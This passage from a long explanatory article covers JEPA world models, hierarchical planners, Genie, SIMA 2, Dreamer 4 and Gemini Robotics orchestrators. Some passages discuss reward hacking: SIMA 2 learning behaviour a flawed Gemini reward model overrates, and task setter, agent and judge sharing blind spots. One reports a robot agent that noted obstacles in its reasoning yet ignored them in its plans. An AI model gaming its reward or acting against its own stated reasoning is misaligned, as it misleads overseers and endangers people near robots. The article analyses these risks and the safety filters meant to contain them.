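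Some of the experiments used camera images of a simulated arm with two joints. When the researchers drew the arm's positions at random from a Gaussian distribution, a linear readout recovered the joint angles with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The overall score never exceeded 0.5 when they trained the encoder on recordings of the arm pursuing targets under a policy learned from reward. With neighbouring frames, the encoder captured one joint moderately well and the other not at all.

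The recordings broke several of the theorem's assumptions at once, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. The result is still a concern for robotics, because most footage of robots shows them trying to do something. Klindt and colleagues suggest collecting data from exploration that resembles a random walk. The theorem doesn't directly cover V-JEPA 2, which prevents collapse in a different way. It also doesn't show that a network will learn the effects of actions correctly.

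Klindt and colleagues also proved that an encoder that recovers the variables up to a rotation allows planning as good as with the true variables, if rotation leaves the cost function unchanged. Distance to a goal meets this condition as long as the goal rotates too. A guardrail about one variable, such as the distance between the arm and a child, generally doesn't. *DSReg* (2026), a follow-up on recovering variables individually, explains that the guarantee leaves this rotation undetermined, so each number in the embedding may mix several real variables. To write a guardrail on one real variable, engineers would first have to find it in the embedding, probably with labelled examples. Byrnes's worry about writing cost functions over numbers with obscure meanings therefore applies even when the encoder works perfectly.

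### How easily the planners fail

Another preprint from May, *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), tested existing world models in conditions that differed from their training. The paper, whose authors include LeCun and Balestriero, introduced a common test platform and used it on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position.

Under familiar conditions, the planners did well but didn't always beat a policy that imitated expert demonstrations. LeWorldModel, a small JEPA trained with SIGReg, succeeded in 94% of Push-T trials, compared with 75% for the imitation policy. DINO-WM, which plans with a ready-made image encoder, reached 92%, and PLDM, another JEPA-style model, reached 78%. On a second task, moving a cube, the imitation policy scored 84%, ahead of LeWorldModel (72%) and PLDM (62%).

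The researchers then changed one feature of Push-T at a time. With nothing changed, LeWorldModel and PLDM each succeeded 50.8% of the time in this test, so its figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. A new background colour cut both to 6%, although colour doesn't affect how a block moves. A new block shape cut LeWorldModel to 12% and PLDM to 14%. DINO-WM started at only 20% and fell to 10% with the new colour and 8% with the new block shape. PLDM did as well with a new agent shape as it had with nothing changed.

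Maes and colleagues also found that prediction error was a poor guide to whether a plan would succeed. Errors grew as conditions became less familiar, but even then the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. A lower average error is therefore weak evidence that a model will plan better.

A hobby project shows the same gap on a longer task. *LeMario* (Bai, July 2026) describes rebuilding LeWorldModel and training it on the video game Super Mario Bros. The model predicted five steps ahead better than strong baselines, and the planner could bring Mario within a few pixels of a nearby goal given as a picture. When the goal was further into the level, the planner couldn't reliably get Mario over the first major obstacle. This is one programmer's implementation, but the failure is what one would expect from a system that plans only a short way ahead and measures progress by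 resemblance to the goal.

### A small model and one 660 times larger

On 29 October 2026, LeCun and Balestriero posted a study that received attention as evidence against language models. In *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, an article for the French site Numerama, Cadot (2026) summarised their claim that a small model trained on good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. The small model was a JEPA with 109 million parameters, trained on text, and the large one was Qwen2.5-72B, from 2024.

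Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, measured how closely each model's arrangement of texts matched a vision model's arrangement of images. Their main benchmark contains 1,024 images with matching texts. For each pair, they found the ten images nearest to its image in the vision model, DINOv2, and the ten texts nearest to its text in the text model, then counted how many pairs were on both lists. The JEPA scored 0.184, or just under two matches in ten, and Qwen scored 0.154. Random lists would score about 0.01.

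A more informative comparison used identical texts to train two models. The JEPA trained on pairs of texts that described the same scene, while the other model trained in the usual way, by predicting the next token (roughly, the next word). The JEPA needed 21.6 million training samples to reach about the same score that next-token prediction reached with 900 million, which is 42 times as many. This is good evidence that learning from matched descriptions is an efficient way to align text with images. However, the JEPA had an advantage because its training used information about which texts described the same scene, and next-token training doesn't.

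The study involved no robot, planner or instructions to carry out. Balestriero and LeCun also state that its theory excludes models that predict the effects of actions. In one demonstration, they used a language model to turn image embeddings into captions. Calling the result a better picture of the world therefore overstates it. A higher score means that the model groups texts more like a vision model groups images, which doesn't show that it can predict what would happen if a robot dropped a cup.

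The result could still matter for LeCun's design. If text and image embeddings lined up closely enough, a planner might convert a sentence such as "the milk is in the fridge" into an image embedding and use that as its goal, without a language model to interpret the sentence. The study did not test this, and two matches in ten is far less precise than a robot arm would need.

### Planners that choose their own subgoals

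V-JEPA 2's planner needed people to supply pictures of intermediate steps for pick-and-place, where the arm must first move away from the goal. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (April 2026) removed this need. Its method, HWM, plans with two world models, a coarse one that predicts in long steps and a fine one that predicts in short steps. The coarse model is used to find a path to the goal, and the states it predicts along the way become targets for the fine model. Given only the final picture, HWM succeeded at pick-and-place on a real Franka arm 70% of the time, compared with 0% for the single-level V-JEPA 2-AC planner.

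In October, a team that included LeCun and Michael Rabbat of AMI Labs went further. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, gave each level its own embedding as well as its own timescale. With two levels, planning consists of solving

$$\min_{A}\,\lVert \hat z^{(2)}_{H}(A)-g^{(2)}\rVert^2 \qquad\text{then}\qquad \min_{a}\,\lVert E^{(2)}(\hat z^{(1)}(a))-\hat z^{(2),*}_{1}\rVert^2$$

The upper planner searches for a sequence of long actions, $A$, whose predicted end state is close to the encoded goal, $g^{(2)}$. The first state on its best path, $\hat z^{(2),*}_{1}$, becomes the subgoal. The lower planner searches for short actions, $a$, whose predicted result, once converted by the upper encoder, $E^{(2)}$, matches that subgoal. The robot acts, and both levels plan again from the new image.

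The largest gain came when a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze. Success rose from 18% with one level to 73% with three, while the planner used less computing power. The upper levels retained the robot's position but not the exact pose of its legs, which changes too fast to predict far ahead. When the planner measured progress in this more abstract embedding but did not plan in stages, it succeeded only 22% of the time. Planning in stages within a single embedding worked better, but the three-level H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often. The benefit therefore seems to come from combining subgoals with a suitable way of describing them.

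Adding levels didn't always help. A fourth level lowered success in the maze to 63%, and a three-level model did badly on Push-T, probably because Push-T's short recordings left too little training data. Zhang, Terver and colleagues also applied the method to real robot footage from Droid, but no robot carried out the plans.

HWM and H-JEPA both test a component that chooses its own subgoals, and both succeed without a language model. Their results are the best experimental support so far for LeCun's view that a planner could take over part of the executive role. In H-JEPA's case, however, the researchers supplied the goal observation and fixed the formula for measuring distance from it, and a step limit ended each attempt. The planner chose a route to the goal, but the experiments did not require it to work out what a person wanted or to decide that the goal should change.

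Choosing subgoals also creates a new way to fail. A bad subgoal from an upper level causes errors at the levels below, according to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), a November paper on speeding up such planners. The paper's remedy is to train a network to propose plans that resemble demonstrated behaviour, which makes the planner less likely to exploit mistakes in the world model. The world model then picks the best of 32 proposals. This should make the planner more reliable, but it also makes its choices depend more on what people have already shown it.

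AMI Labs wants robots to start from requests less specific than a picture. At a machine-learning conference in July, its co-founder Pascale Fung said that a robot must break a request such as "clean my room" into subtasks and then into small motor movements, according to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* (2026). H-JEPA addresses the later stages of that process. A robot using its planner would still need a person or another model to turn "clean my room" into an image of the finished room. Some JEPA-based robot policies do take instructions in words, but the tests of one, *JEPA Dots* (2026), measured how well it carried out specified manipulation tasks.

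## SIMA 2 and Genie 3: a language model acting in a generated world

Google DeepMind combines language models and world models differently from LeCun. In its SIMA 2 experiments, a Gemini language model interprets the request and chooses the actions. In some experiments, a world model called Genie 3 generates the scene around the agent. The agent moves around in this scene much as a person would in a video game, and doesn't search the world model's predictions for a good plan as V-JEPA 2's planner does.

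### How Genie 3 generates a scene

A user of Genie 3 types a description, such as a kitchen with a carton of milk on the counter, and then explores the scene in real time. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, explain that the model creates the scene frame by frame, 24 times a second, from the description and the user's actions. In simplified form, each new frame is a sample from

$$p(o_{t+1}\mid o_{0:t},\,a_t,\,w)$$

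where $w$ is the description, $o_{0:t}$ is the frames so far and $a_t$ is the user's latest action. The user can also type an event partway through, such as a change in the weather or the arrival of a new character, which in effect changes $w$.

Genie 3 uses earlier frames to work out where everything in a room was, whereas some other methods store an explicit 3D model. If the user turns away from a carton of milk and looks back a minute later, the carton will be in the right place only if the model can recover its position from minute-old frames. Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that this visual memory extends back up to about a minute and that scenes stay largely consistent for several minutes. Small errors build up when a model generates video this way, and Genie 3 supports only a few minutes of continuous use. Agents can perform only a few actions directly, and the model has trouble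 simulating several independent agents at once.

The formula has no term for a goal. When DeepMind's researchers placed an earlier SIMA agent in Genie 3's worlds, they gave the goals to the agent, which sent navigation commands to Genie 3. According to Parker-Holder and Fruchter, Genie 3 is "not aware of the agent's goal" and only simulates what follows from the agent's actions, so it does not set goals. They also forecast a supporting role for world models, calling them a stepping stone to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, because they can supply unlimited training environments for agents.

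Google later opened an experimental version to paying subscribers in the United States through *Project Genie*. World Labs' Atlas, from November 2026, is another world generator.

### One network for reasoning and key presses

SIMA stands for Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent. The first version turned short instructions such as "turn left" into keyboard and mouse actions in commercial video games, but couldn't produce text. The second version, which Google DeepMind announced in *SIMA 2* (November 2025), has a Gemini model at its core.

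*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), the accompanying paper, describes that core as a fine-tuned version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model. The model receives an instruction and the recent frames on the screen, but no hidden information from the game. It outputs text in a fixed format, which a simple program converts into key presses, mouse movements, remarks to the user or private reasoning. SIMA 2 is therefore a vision-language-action model that can still hold a conversation.

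In one example, a user told the agent to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato. The model wrote that this meant the red house down the street, then produced the key presses to walk there. The same network therefore chose both the subgoal and the actions.

The team trained SIMA 2 on gameplay mixed with some of Gemini's original training data, which preserved the model's abilities in vision, dialogue and reasoning. Most of the gameplay came from people. Some played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, one giving live instructions and the other carrying them out, so that the words came before the actions.

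Recordings of people playing contain no written reasoning, so the team chose a relatively small number of good examples and used a larger model, Gemini Pro, to add reasoning and dialogue that matched the events on screen. The team also included moments when the player did nothing after completing a task, which helped teach the agent to stay still once it had finished.

The last stage of training was reinforcement learning. Each practice task combined a saved game state, an instruction and a function that checked for success. Google contractors suggested most of the tasks. Reward shaped SIMA 2's behaviour during training, but in use the agent takes its goal from the user's words.

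### Success rates in familiar and unfamiliar games

The team compared SIMA 2 with SIMA 1 and with human players:

| Where the agents played | SIMA 2 and SIMA 1 | SIMA 2 and people |
|---|---|---|
| Games used in training | SIMA 2's average success rate was about double | SIMA 2 came close to experienced players, but lagged in combat and gathering resources |
| ASKA, a Viking survival game not used in training | SIMA 2 was more than 10 percentage points ahead | First-time players succeeded about 32% of the time on 25 of the tasks |
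| MineDojo, a set of Minecraft tasks not used in training | SIMA 2 was more than 10 points ahead, and completed tasks of 26 types out of 50, against 2 | First-time players succeeded about 19% of the time on 16 of the tasks |
| Genie 3 worlds | Demonstrations of SIMA 2 only | No human comparison |

The comparisons with people need some care because some tasks had time limits as short as three seconds. People often failed by running out of time, while the agents more often failed by exploring badly. First-time players also improve within two or three tasks, so the low human scores reflect only the first few minutes with a new game. In the Genie 3 worlds, SIMA 2 could navigate to places the user named, even though it had trained only in games and research simulators. This is promising, but navigation is the easiest thing to do in a world that allows few other actions.

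The improvement over SIMA 1 can't be attributed to Gemini alone, because the examples with added reasoning were also new. Gemini's broad knowledge of the world was clearly not enough for it to act well without gameplay training. Without that training, Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks and the larger Pro model in 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts.

The best evidence for the language model's contribution is that SIMA 2 followed kinds of instructions that its gameplay data did not contain. It followed requests in French, German and Mandarin, although the instructions in that data were all in English. When given an axe emoji and a tree emoji, it chopped down a tree.

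After being trained to play games, SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower than the original model on a coding test, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on graduate-level science questions. SIMA Team call the losses modest, but a loss of nearly a fifth seems substantial when the main reason for using a language model is its reasoning.

The team split the job again by having Gemini Pro direct SIMA 2. Gemini Pro ran less often, since a large model is too slow to choose every key press. At regular intervals, it received the recent video and its own previous summary, then wrote a new summary and the next instruction for SIMA 2. Together, the two models built a campfire from a diagram by gathering the materials, opening the build menu and placing the fire. In another demonstration, a user told the agent to do the opposite of every later instruction, and it did. Google DeepMind similarly uses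 Gemini to direct a separate controller for robots. The team gave examples of the combined game agent at work but no success rates, so it is unclear how much Gemini Pro helps.

Google DeepMind lists very long tasks among SIMA 2's weaknesses, especially those that require many steps of reasoning and checks on whether the goal has been met. It also says the agent's memory is short because a longer one would slow its reactions. Tracking a goal and recognising when it has been met are central to the executive role, so SIMA 2 is good evidence that a language model can run an agent for a short task, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for a task that lasts all day.

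### Gemini as teacher and examiner

SIMA 2 can also practise without new human demonstrations. The loop has four steps:

1. A Gemini model, the task setter, receives the current scene and writes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task. In a Genie 3 world, Genie 3 generates each new frame in response to the agent's actions.
3. Another Gemini model, the reward model, takes the video and gives it a score from 0 to 100. The scoring rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it wasted actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
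4. The system stores the attempt with its score, and SIMA 2 trains on the collection before the next round. The task setter can use the scores to assign more practice in weak skills.

People still set the overall purpose. They wrote the task setter's prompt, and in ASKA they used it to focus the model on skills that advance the game. They also adjusted the scoring rubric until its results agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos. Within those limits, one Gemini model chooses each task and another decides whether the agent has succeeded. Language models therefore have more authority to set goals here than in ordinary use, where a person types the instruction.

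The team first tested the scoring and training steps on a fixed set of ASKA tasks, without the task setter. SIMA 2 initially passed fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it passed them all, and it scored higher on average than people with hours of experience in the game. The same reward model guided the training and produced these scores, so the scores alone can't show whether the agent got better at the tasks or learned behavior that the reward model wrongly scores as success.

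A second test is more convincing. The team ran the full loop in ASKA, then manually gave the improved agent instructions and recorded how far it got through the game's sequence of tools and buildings. It built a shelter within an hour and progressed much further than the original SIMA 2. The game determined whether the shelter existed, so inflated scores from a reward model could not have produced this result.

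In the Genie 3 experiment, the researchers trained the agent in generated urban scenes and tested it in natural ones. A typical training task was to find a lollipop in a sweet shop, and one test task was to reach a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most test tasks. Some of what the agent learned carried over to new surroundings, though again only the reward model measured the gain.

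Byrnes's worry about the learned cost terms in LeCun's design also applies to SIMA 2. Training on a flawed score can lead SIMA 2 to actions that the reward model overrates, though more slowly than the plan search in LeCun's design, which SIMA 2 doesn't use. Using Gemini models as the task setter, the agent and the reward model may make this worse, because all three could share a blind spot. In a Genie 3 world, the agent might also learn a trick that works only because the simulation is wrong.

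### Dreamer 4: practice inside a learned world

Another Google DeepMind project trained an agent inside a world model without putting a language model in charge. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned to play Minecraft from recordings alone. The motive was to avoid trial and error in the real world, where a half-trained robot could break things or hurt someone.

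The researchers first trained the world model to predict what happens next, using 2,541 hours of recorded human play that included the players' key presses and mouse movements. They then added an input specifying the current task and trained the network to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards. Finally, the policy was trained in sequences that the world model generated, without access to the actual game.

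The reward came from the recordings, which already included a log of events in the game. The researchers selected 20 tasks and marked each as rewarded at the moment when the log showed its completion. A small network learned to predict those marks, and its predictions served as the reward during practice. The policy learned from a running total of them:

$$R_t^{\lambda}=r_t+\gamma c_t\big[(1-\lambda)v_t+\lambda R_{t+1}^{\lambda}\big]$$

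Here $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $v_t$ is a learned estimate of the reward still to come, and $c_t$ is zero if the episode has ended. $\lambda$ determines how much the total relies on that estimate. Training made the chosen action more likely if the total at that moment was at least as high as the estimate, and less likely otherwise. A further term kept the policy close to the behaviour it had learned from people.

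The discount factor, $\gamma$, was 0.997 per step. At 20 steps a second, a reward loses half its weight with about every 12 seconds of delay. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond, so a reward for the diamond alone would have had almost no influence on the first actions. Dreamer 4 instead learned from reward to pursue intermediate tasks, which it followed in a fixed sequence that the researchers had written.

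Hafner and colleagues also prevented the task from directly influencing the world model's predictions. Otherwise, the model might have learned to predict a diamond because the agent was looking for one. Like Genie 3, Dreamer 4's world model therefore simulates the consequences of actions without any information about the goal. Genie 3 has more limited controls, however. According to Hafner and colleagues, it accepts only camera movements and one generic "interact" button, which are too few for Minecraft's keyboard and mouse controls.

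In 1,000 one-hour games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time. It found diamonds in only 0.7% of games, but no earlier agent had found any after learning only from recordings. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google, to imitate the same human players. The resulting vision-language-action model made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games.

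Dreamer 4 had the advantage of practising with rewards, while the VLA only imitated people. The researchers therefore also tested Dreamer 4 before its practice stage, when it too had only imitated, and it still did better than the VLA. This is good evidence that learning to predict video can prepare a model to control an agent better than learning from text and images does, at least in a single game with plenty of recordings. It doesn't show that a world model should choose the goals, because people chose them. Dreamer 4 identified each task by a code, but Hafner and colleagues note that they could easily have used text, so a language model could supply the tasks without much difficulty.

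### Genie 4 and Hassabis's expectations

On 27 October 2026, Google DeepMind introduced Genie 4, in which Gemini also helps to direct the simulation. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) write in *Genie 4* that Gemini models power the system's steering. The Chinese news site ifeng reports in *空气动力学、碰撞都能模拟* (2026) that Gemini monitors the scene while Genie 4 generates it, breaks a goal into steps, tracks progress and confirms that each step is complete. An executive core does the same jobs for an agent, but here Gemini uses them to control events in a simulated world. If a user asked for a kitchen fire, for example, Gemini would plan the stages while Genie 4 generated the smoke.

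Genie 4 is still an early system. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that only selected testers can use it. Visual inconsistencies still accumulate in longer sessions, according to *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (gen-ai.news, 2026). *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (gen-ai.news, 2026) puts the maximum length at about two minutes, up from one. Google had earlier described Genie 3 as running for a few minutes, so the shorter figures may refer to limits on what users can generate.

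In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, members of the Genie team describe world models as a young field, roughly where language models were in 2021. Jack Parker-Holder, who co-wrote the Genie 3 announcement, expects a few major companies to shape the market in the coming years. He sees the greatest potential in simulating how people behave in unpredictable situations. Such a simulator would be better for training household robots.

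Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agrees with LeCun that text is not enough. At the Cannes advertising festival in June 2026, he argued that models that improve themselves only through text and code would not reach AGI, because intelligence must include an understanding of the physical world. According to ifeng's report on the conversation, *现代AI九成突破都来自我们* (2026), this is why the company invests in its video models Veo and Omni. Hassabis also compared human imagination to a physics simulator, drawing on his 2007 research on the brain.

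LeCun concludes from a similar argument that language models should lose their central place. Hassabis's remarks leave the question of control open, but his company's systems give a clearer indication. The SIMA 2 paper, which Hassabis co-wrote, puts Gemini in charge of the agent, and Genie 4 has Gemini plan events in the simulation. Judging by these systems, Google DeepMind appears to expect Gemini, trained on far more than text and supported by world models, to lead. The company also has a commercial interest in Gemini taking that role.

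## Gemini Robotics: a language model that directs robot controllers

In its game experiments, Google DeepMind used one network, SIMA 2, to choose both the subgoals and the key presses. Its robots divide planning and movement between two models. An embodied-reasoning (ER) model plans the task, calls tools, judges progress and talks to people, and a vision-language-action (VLA) model turns each instruction into movement. Google introduced the pair with Gemini Robotics 1.5 in September 2025 and kept it in Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026.

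*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) calls the ER model an orchestrator, meaning a model that splits a task into steps, calls other models or tools to carry them out, and checks progress. Its tools include web search and the VLA, which is the only one of the two models that outputs motor commands. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (Parada, 2025), Google made both models by further training the same language model, Gemini, on different data.

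### Packing a suitcase

The technical report gives the example of a person asking a robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. The table shows how both models handle that task.

| Event | Who or what acts | Effect on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A person asks for a suitcase packed for London | The person | Sets the overall goal |
| With permission, the ER model looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, and chooses suitable clothes | ER model | Makes the goal specific |
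| It sends the instruction "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" | ER model | Sets a subgoal |
| The VLA writes a shorter step, "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe" | VLA | Sets a smaller subgoal, lasting a few seconds |
| The jacket slips and lands near the other hand, so the VLA switches hands | VLA | Changes the smaller subgoal |
| Camera images show the jacket in the suitcase | ER model | Ends the subgoal and sets the next one |
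| A step fails, or the person asks for a warmer coat | ER model | Changes the plan |
| Camera images show the last item in the suitcase | ER model | Ends the task |

The slip comes from a different trial, in which a humanoid robot dropped a water bottle from its right hand. The VLA's next written step was to pick the bottle up with its left hand. The rows after that apply the orchestrator's general duties to the suitcase.

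The person never mentioned a jacket. The ER model decided that a trip to London called for one, so it had much more authority over the goal than V-JEPA 2's planner, which received every goal as a picture. The VLA has some authority too. In its "thinking" mode, it writes a short text before it moves, and the arrangement has three stages:

$$g_t \sim \pi_{\text{ER}}(\,\cdot \mid \ell, I_{0:t}, d), \qquad h_t \sim \pi_{\text{VLA}}(\,\cdot \mid g_t, I_t), \qquad A_t \sim \pi_{\text{VLA}}(\,\cdot \mid h_t, g_t, I_t)$$

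This simplified version adds two terms to Kadam and Parsa's two-level formula: $d$, what the ER model has looked up, and $h_t$, the shorter step the VLA writes before choosing its actions. As in their formula, only the upper model receives the person's request, so if the ER model misreads the weather forecast, the VLA will correctly follow instructions to pack the wrong clothes.

### How much the orchestrator adds

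The Gemini Robotics team compared three systems on eight long tasks, using two kinds of two-armed robot. In the simplest system, the VLA worked alone and wrote out its own steps. In the other two, an orchestrator directed the same VLA, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, as the orchestrator in one and ER 1.5 in the other. The tasks included sorting rubbish, returning a desk to an arrangement the robot had to remember, and a nine-step task of putting blocks in a drawer.

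The VLA alone scored at most 44% on a measure that gives credit for partial progress. The ER 1.5 pair often scored close to 80%, and on the more complex tasks it made nearly twice as much progress as the pair with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team also sorted the failures of the two pairs by cause:

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash directing | ER 1.5 directing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
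| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA unable to complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Nearly three quarters of the improvement came from fewer planning errors. Both pairs used the same VLA, but its failures also fell, perhaps because clearer instructions are easier to carry out.

The gap between the VLA alone and the full system is harder to interpret. At least three of the eight tasks required a web search, which the orchestrator handles in this design. The VLA is also the smaller model, and its training focused on actions. The gap could therefore come from the orchestrator's greater capability and better tools rather than from its separation from the controller. A fairer test would have compared the full system with a single network that had ER 1.5's size, training and tools, but the team didn't run one.

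Google later compared two generations of its orchestrator, and Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 consistently outperformed ER 1.6 with a VLA moving a real robot, with a VLA in simulation, and with a person operating the robot remotely. Remote operation is the most useful mode for judging the orchestrator because a skilled operator makes few of the mistakes a VLA makes, so most remaining errors are in the instructions. Pyo and colleagues gave their planners a perfect robot body for the same reason.

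An orchestrator also has to know when a step is over. In one of Google's tests, ER 2 sorted each frame of a video into one of five bands of progress, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. It chose the right band 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Confusing neighbouring bands may do little harm mid-task, but at the end it could make a robot stop tightening a light bulb too soon. In another test, ER 2 had to find a critical moment, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was right 91.3% of the time, and its average error was 0.96 seconds, which is long enough for a nearly full cup to overflow.

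Recognising failure is more valuable when the controller fails often. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives success rates from Google's charts for the Gemini Robotics 2 VLA on an Apollo humanoid with five-fingered hands. The robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a bulb, 36% of attempts to screw one in and 44% of attempts to tie a rubbish bag. If every attempt to screw in a bulb had the same 36% chance of success and a failed attempt broke nothing, an orchestrator that always recognised failure could raise the success rate to 74% by allowing three attempts. Retrying would help less in practice, since a dropped bulb ends the task. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, said true dexterity remains a distant goal.

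### Refusing an instruction and asking for help

With Gemini Robotics 2, Google introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for the safety of orchestrators. One of the hazard questions in the preceding version, ASIMOV-2.0, was based on a real injury record and described a three-year-old who had put one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model had to identify the most likely injury and judge whether telling the grandmother would reduce the risk.

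ASIMOV-Agentic tests how a model behaves when directing a robot. Hansen and Xu list four abilities: enforcing safety constraints, monitoring the surroundings, judging whether a task is physically possible, and asking a person for clarification. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, adds that the orchestrator should refuse unsafe tool calls and ask for human help when uncertain. In the kitchen, a good orchestrator would refuse to have the arm carry hot oil over a child, report that a full crate is too heavy to lift, and ask which of two open milk cartons to keep.

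Google's description of the refusals is confusing, but it probably means that the orchestrator must decline to send the VLA a dangerous instruction, even if a person has asked for it. That would give the language model a veto over the person's goal as well as control of the subgoals. Parada writes of unsafe tool calls "from a VLA", which The Next Web took to mean that the reasoning model rejects commands from the action model. In the design that Google published in 2025, however, the orchestrator calls the VLA.

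A veto on instructions can't prevent every accident, because a controller can carry out a harmless instruction dangerously. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on agents that control physical machines, gives the example of a robot that puts a coffee pot on the burner but hits another object on the way. It cites SafeVLA-Bench, which checks recordings of simulated robots against safety rules. Tabletop policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time were unsafe in 18–28% of episodes. In a set of simulated household tasks, 38–56% of successful attempts broke at least one rule.

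Written reasoning doesn't guarantee caution either. The same paper describes agents that wrote code to control a robot and knocked obstacles out of place in most episodes, despite instructions to avoid them. One agent discussed the obstacles in its written reasoning but ignored them in its plans. An orchestrator could likewise answer a question about a hazard correctly and then send an instruction that ignores the hazard, which is a good reason to test its tool calls as well as its answers.

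Google doesn't present the orchestrator as a sufficient safeguard. Its model card for ER 2 tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, such as healthcare or transport. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the feature that stops a robot when people come near is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, Byrne and Xia (2025) tell developers to add their own emergency stops and collision avoidance. A system outside both models should therefore have the final power to stop the robot.

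### Gemini Robotics 2.5 in a car factory

Google released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduces it as a vision-language-action model (VLA), so the release replaced the model that controls the robot but kept the division of work between that model and the embodied-reasoning model that directs it. In early December, Google DeepMind still offered ER 2 as its embodied-reasoning model.

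Google tested the new pair of models with the robot maker Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 humanoids moved loose metal brackets from bins to containers. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that an ER model handled the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, and that the robots succeeded 96% of the time.

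ifeng gives more of the conditions. The robots had to pick the brackets in the order in which the production line needed them. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that the model improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and lost little performance when it moved to the real line. The project is still a proof of concept, and Google has not disclosed the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line.

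The robot is much closer to being useful if the 96% success rate refers to whole containers rather than single brackets. If it refers to single brackets and errors are independent, the robot would fill a ten-bracket container correctly only about two times in three.

The trial is weaker evidence about the executive core than it seems from the figure. The factory set the goal, the parts and their order, so the ER model mainly had to track which bracket came next. A conventional program might have done that equally well, but the published results don't include one for comparison. The eight tasks from 2025 were a harder test of the orchestrator because it had to work out what the person wanted.

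### Would faster hardware merge the two models?

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* makes a loose forecast when it calls the combination of robust low-level control and high-level reasoning "the critical path" to capable physical agents. The forecast has no date and doesn't specify that the two functions must remain in separate networks. They may be separate now only because a large model is too slow to control a robot arm.

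There is good evidence that speed matters. The Gemini Robotics team tested how well models could detect success in real time. They ran the models on recordings five times a second, simulated the delay before each answer, and scored every frame using the latest answer that would have arrived by then. Models often took so long that the scene had changed by the time they answered. Byrne and Xia explain that developers can give ER 1.5 more time to think about a complicated assembly, or less when they need a quick response. Google built ER 2 on Gemini 3.5 Flash, from its faster line of models. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 finds critical moments about as accurately as much larger models while running four times as fast.

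Networks add further delay. Google makes a smaller VLA, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, for robots that have to work without a connection. If Google merged the orchestrator with the VLA, it would have to fit the combined model on the robot or send a constant stream of motor commands from a data centre. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists several methods meant to reduce such problems. Some compress a VLA or divide it between the robot and a remote server. Another predicts where the robot will be when it carries out an action, and plans from there.

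The VLA has already taken over part of the orchestrator's work. Its thinking mode breaks instructions into steps, moves on when a step succeeds and recovers from some mistakes. This substantially improved performance on multi-step tasks. The Gemini Robotics team attributes the VLA's weaker planning partly to its size, so a larger VLA on faster chips might close much of the gap between 44% and 80%, especially if it could also search the web.

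Speed is only one reason for the design. ER 2 can direct any VLA, and in one demonstration it directed Boston Dynamics' Spot by calling Spot's existing functions for walking and moving its arm. It can also coordinate an Apollo humanoid and a pair of Franka arms on a shared task, where something has to divide the work between the robots however fast each one's model runs. Separate models are also easier to improve, as Google showed in November when it replaced the VLA and kept ER 2.

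Safety is another reason to keep the language model and the controller separate. When one sends the other instructions in words, engineers can record them, and another program can block a dangerous one before the robot moves. *Towards Agentic Robots* lists systems that do this, including one that checks proposed actions against rules about what may happen and in what order, and has the model propose a different action if one breaks a rule. Engineers could add a similar filter to a merged model's motor commands, but a dangerous plan would be harder to recognise in a list of joint movements. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that researchers who let a frontier model drive a robot's gripper directly, without a specialised controller, stopped their real-world tests after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

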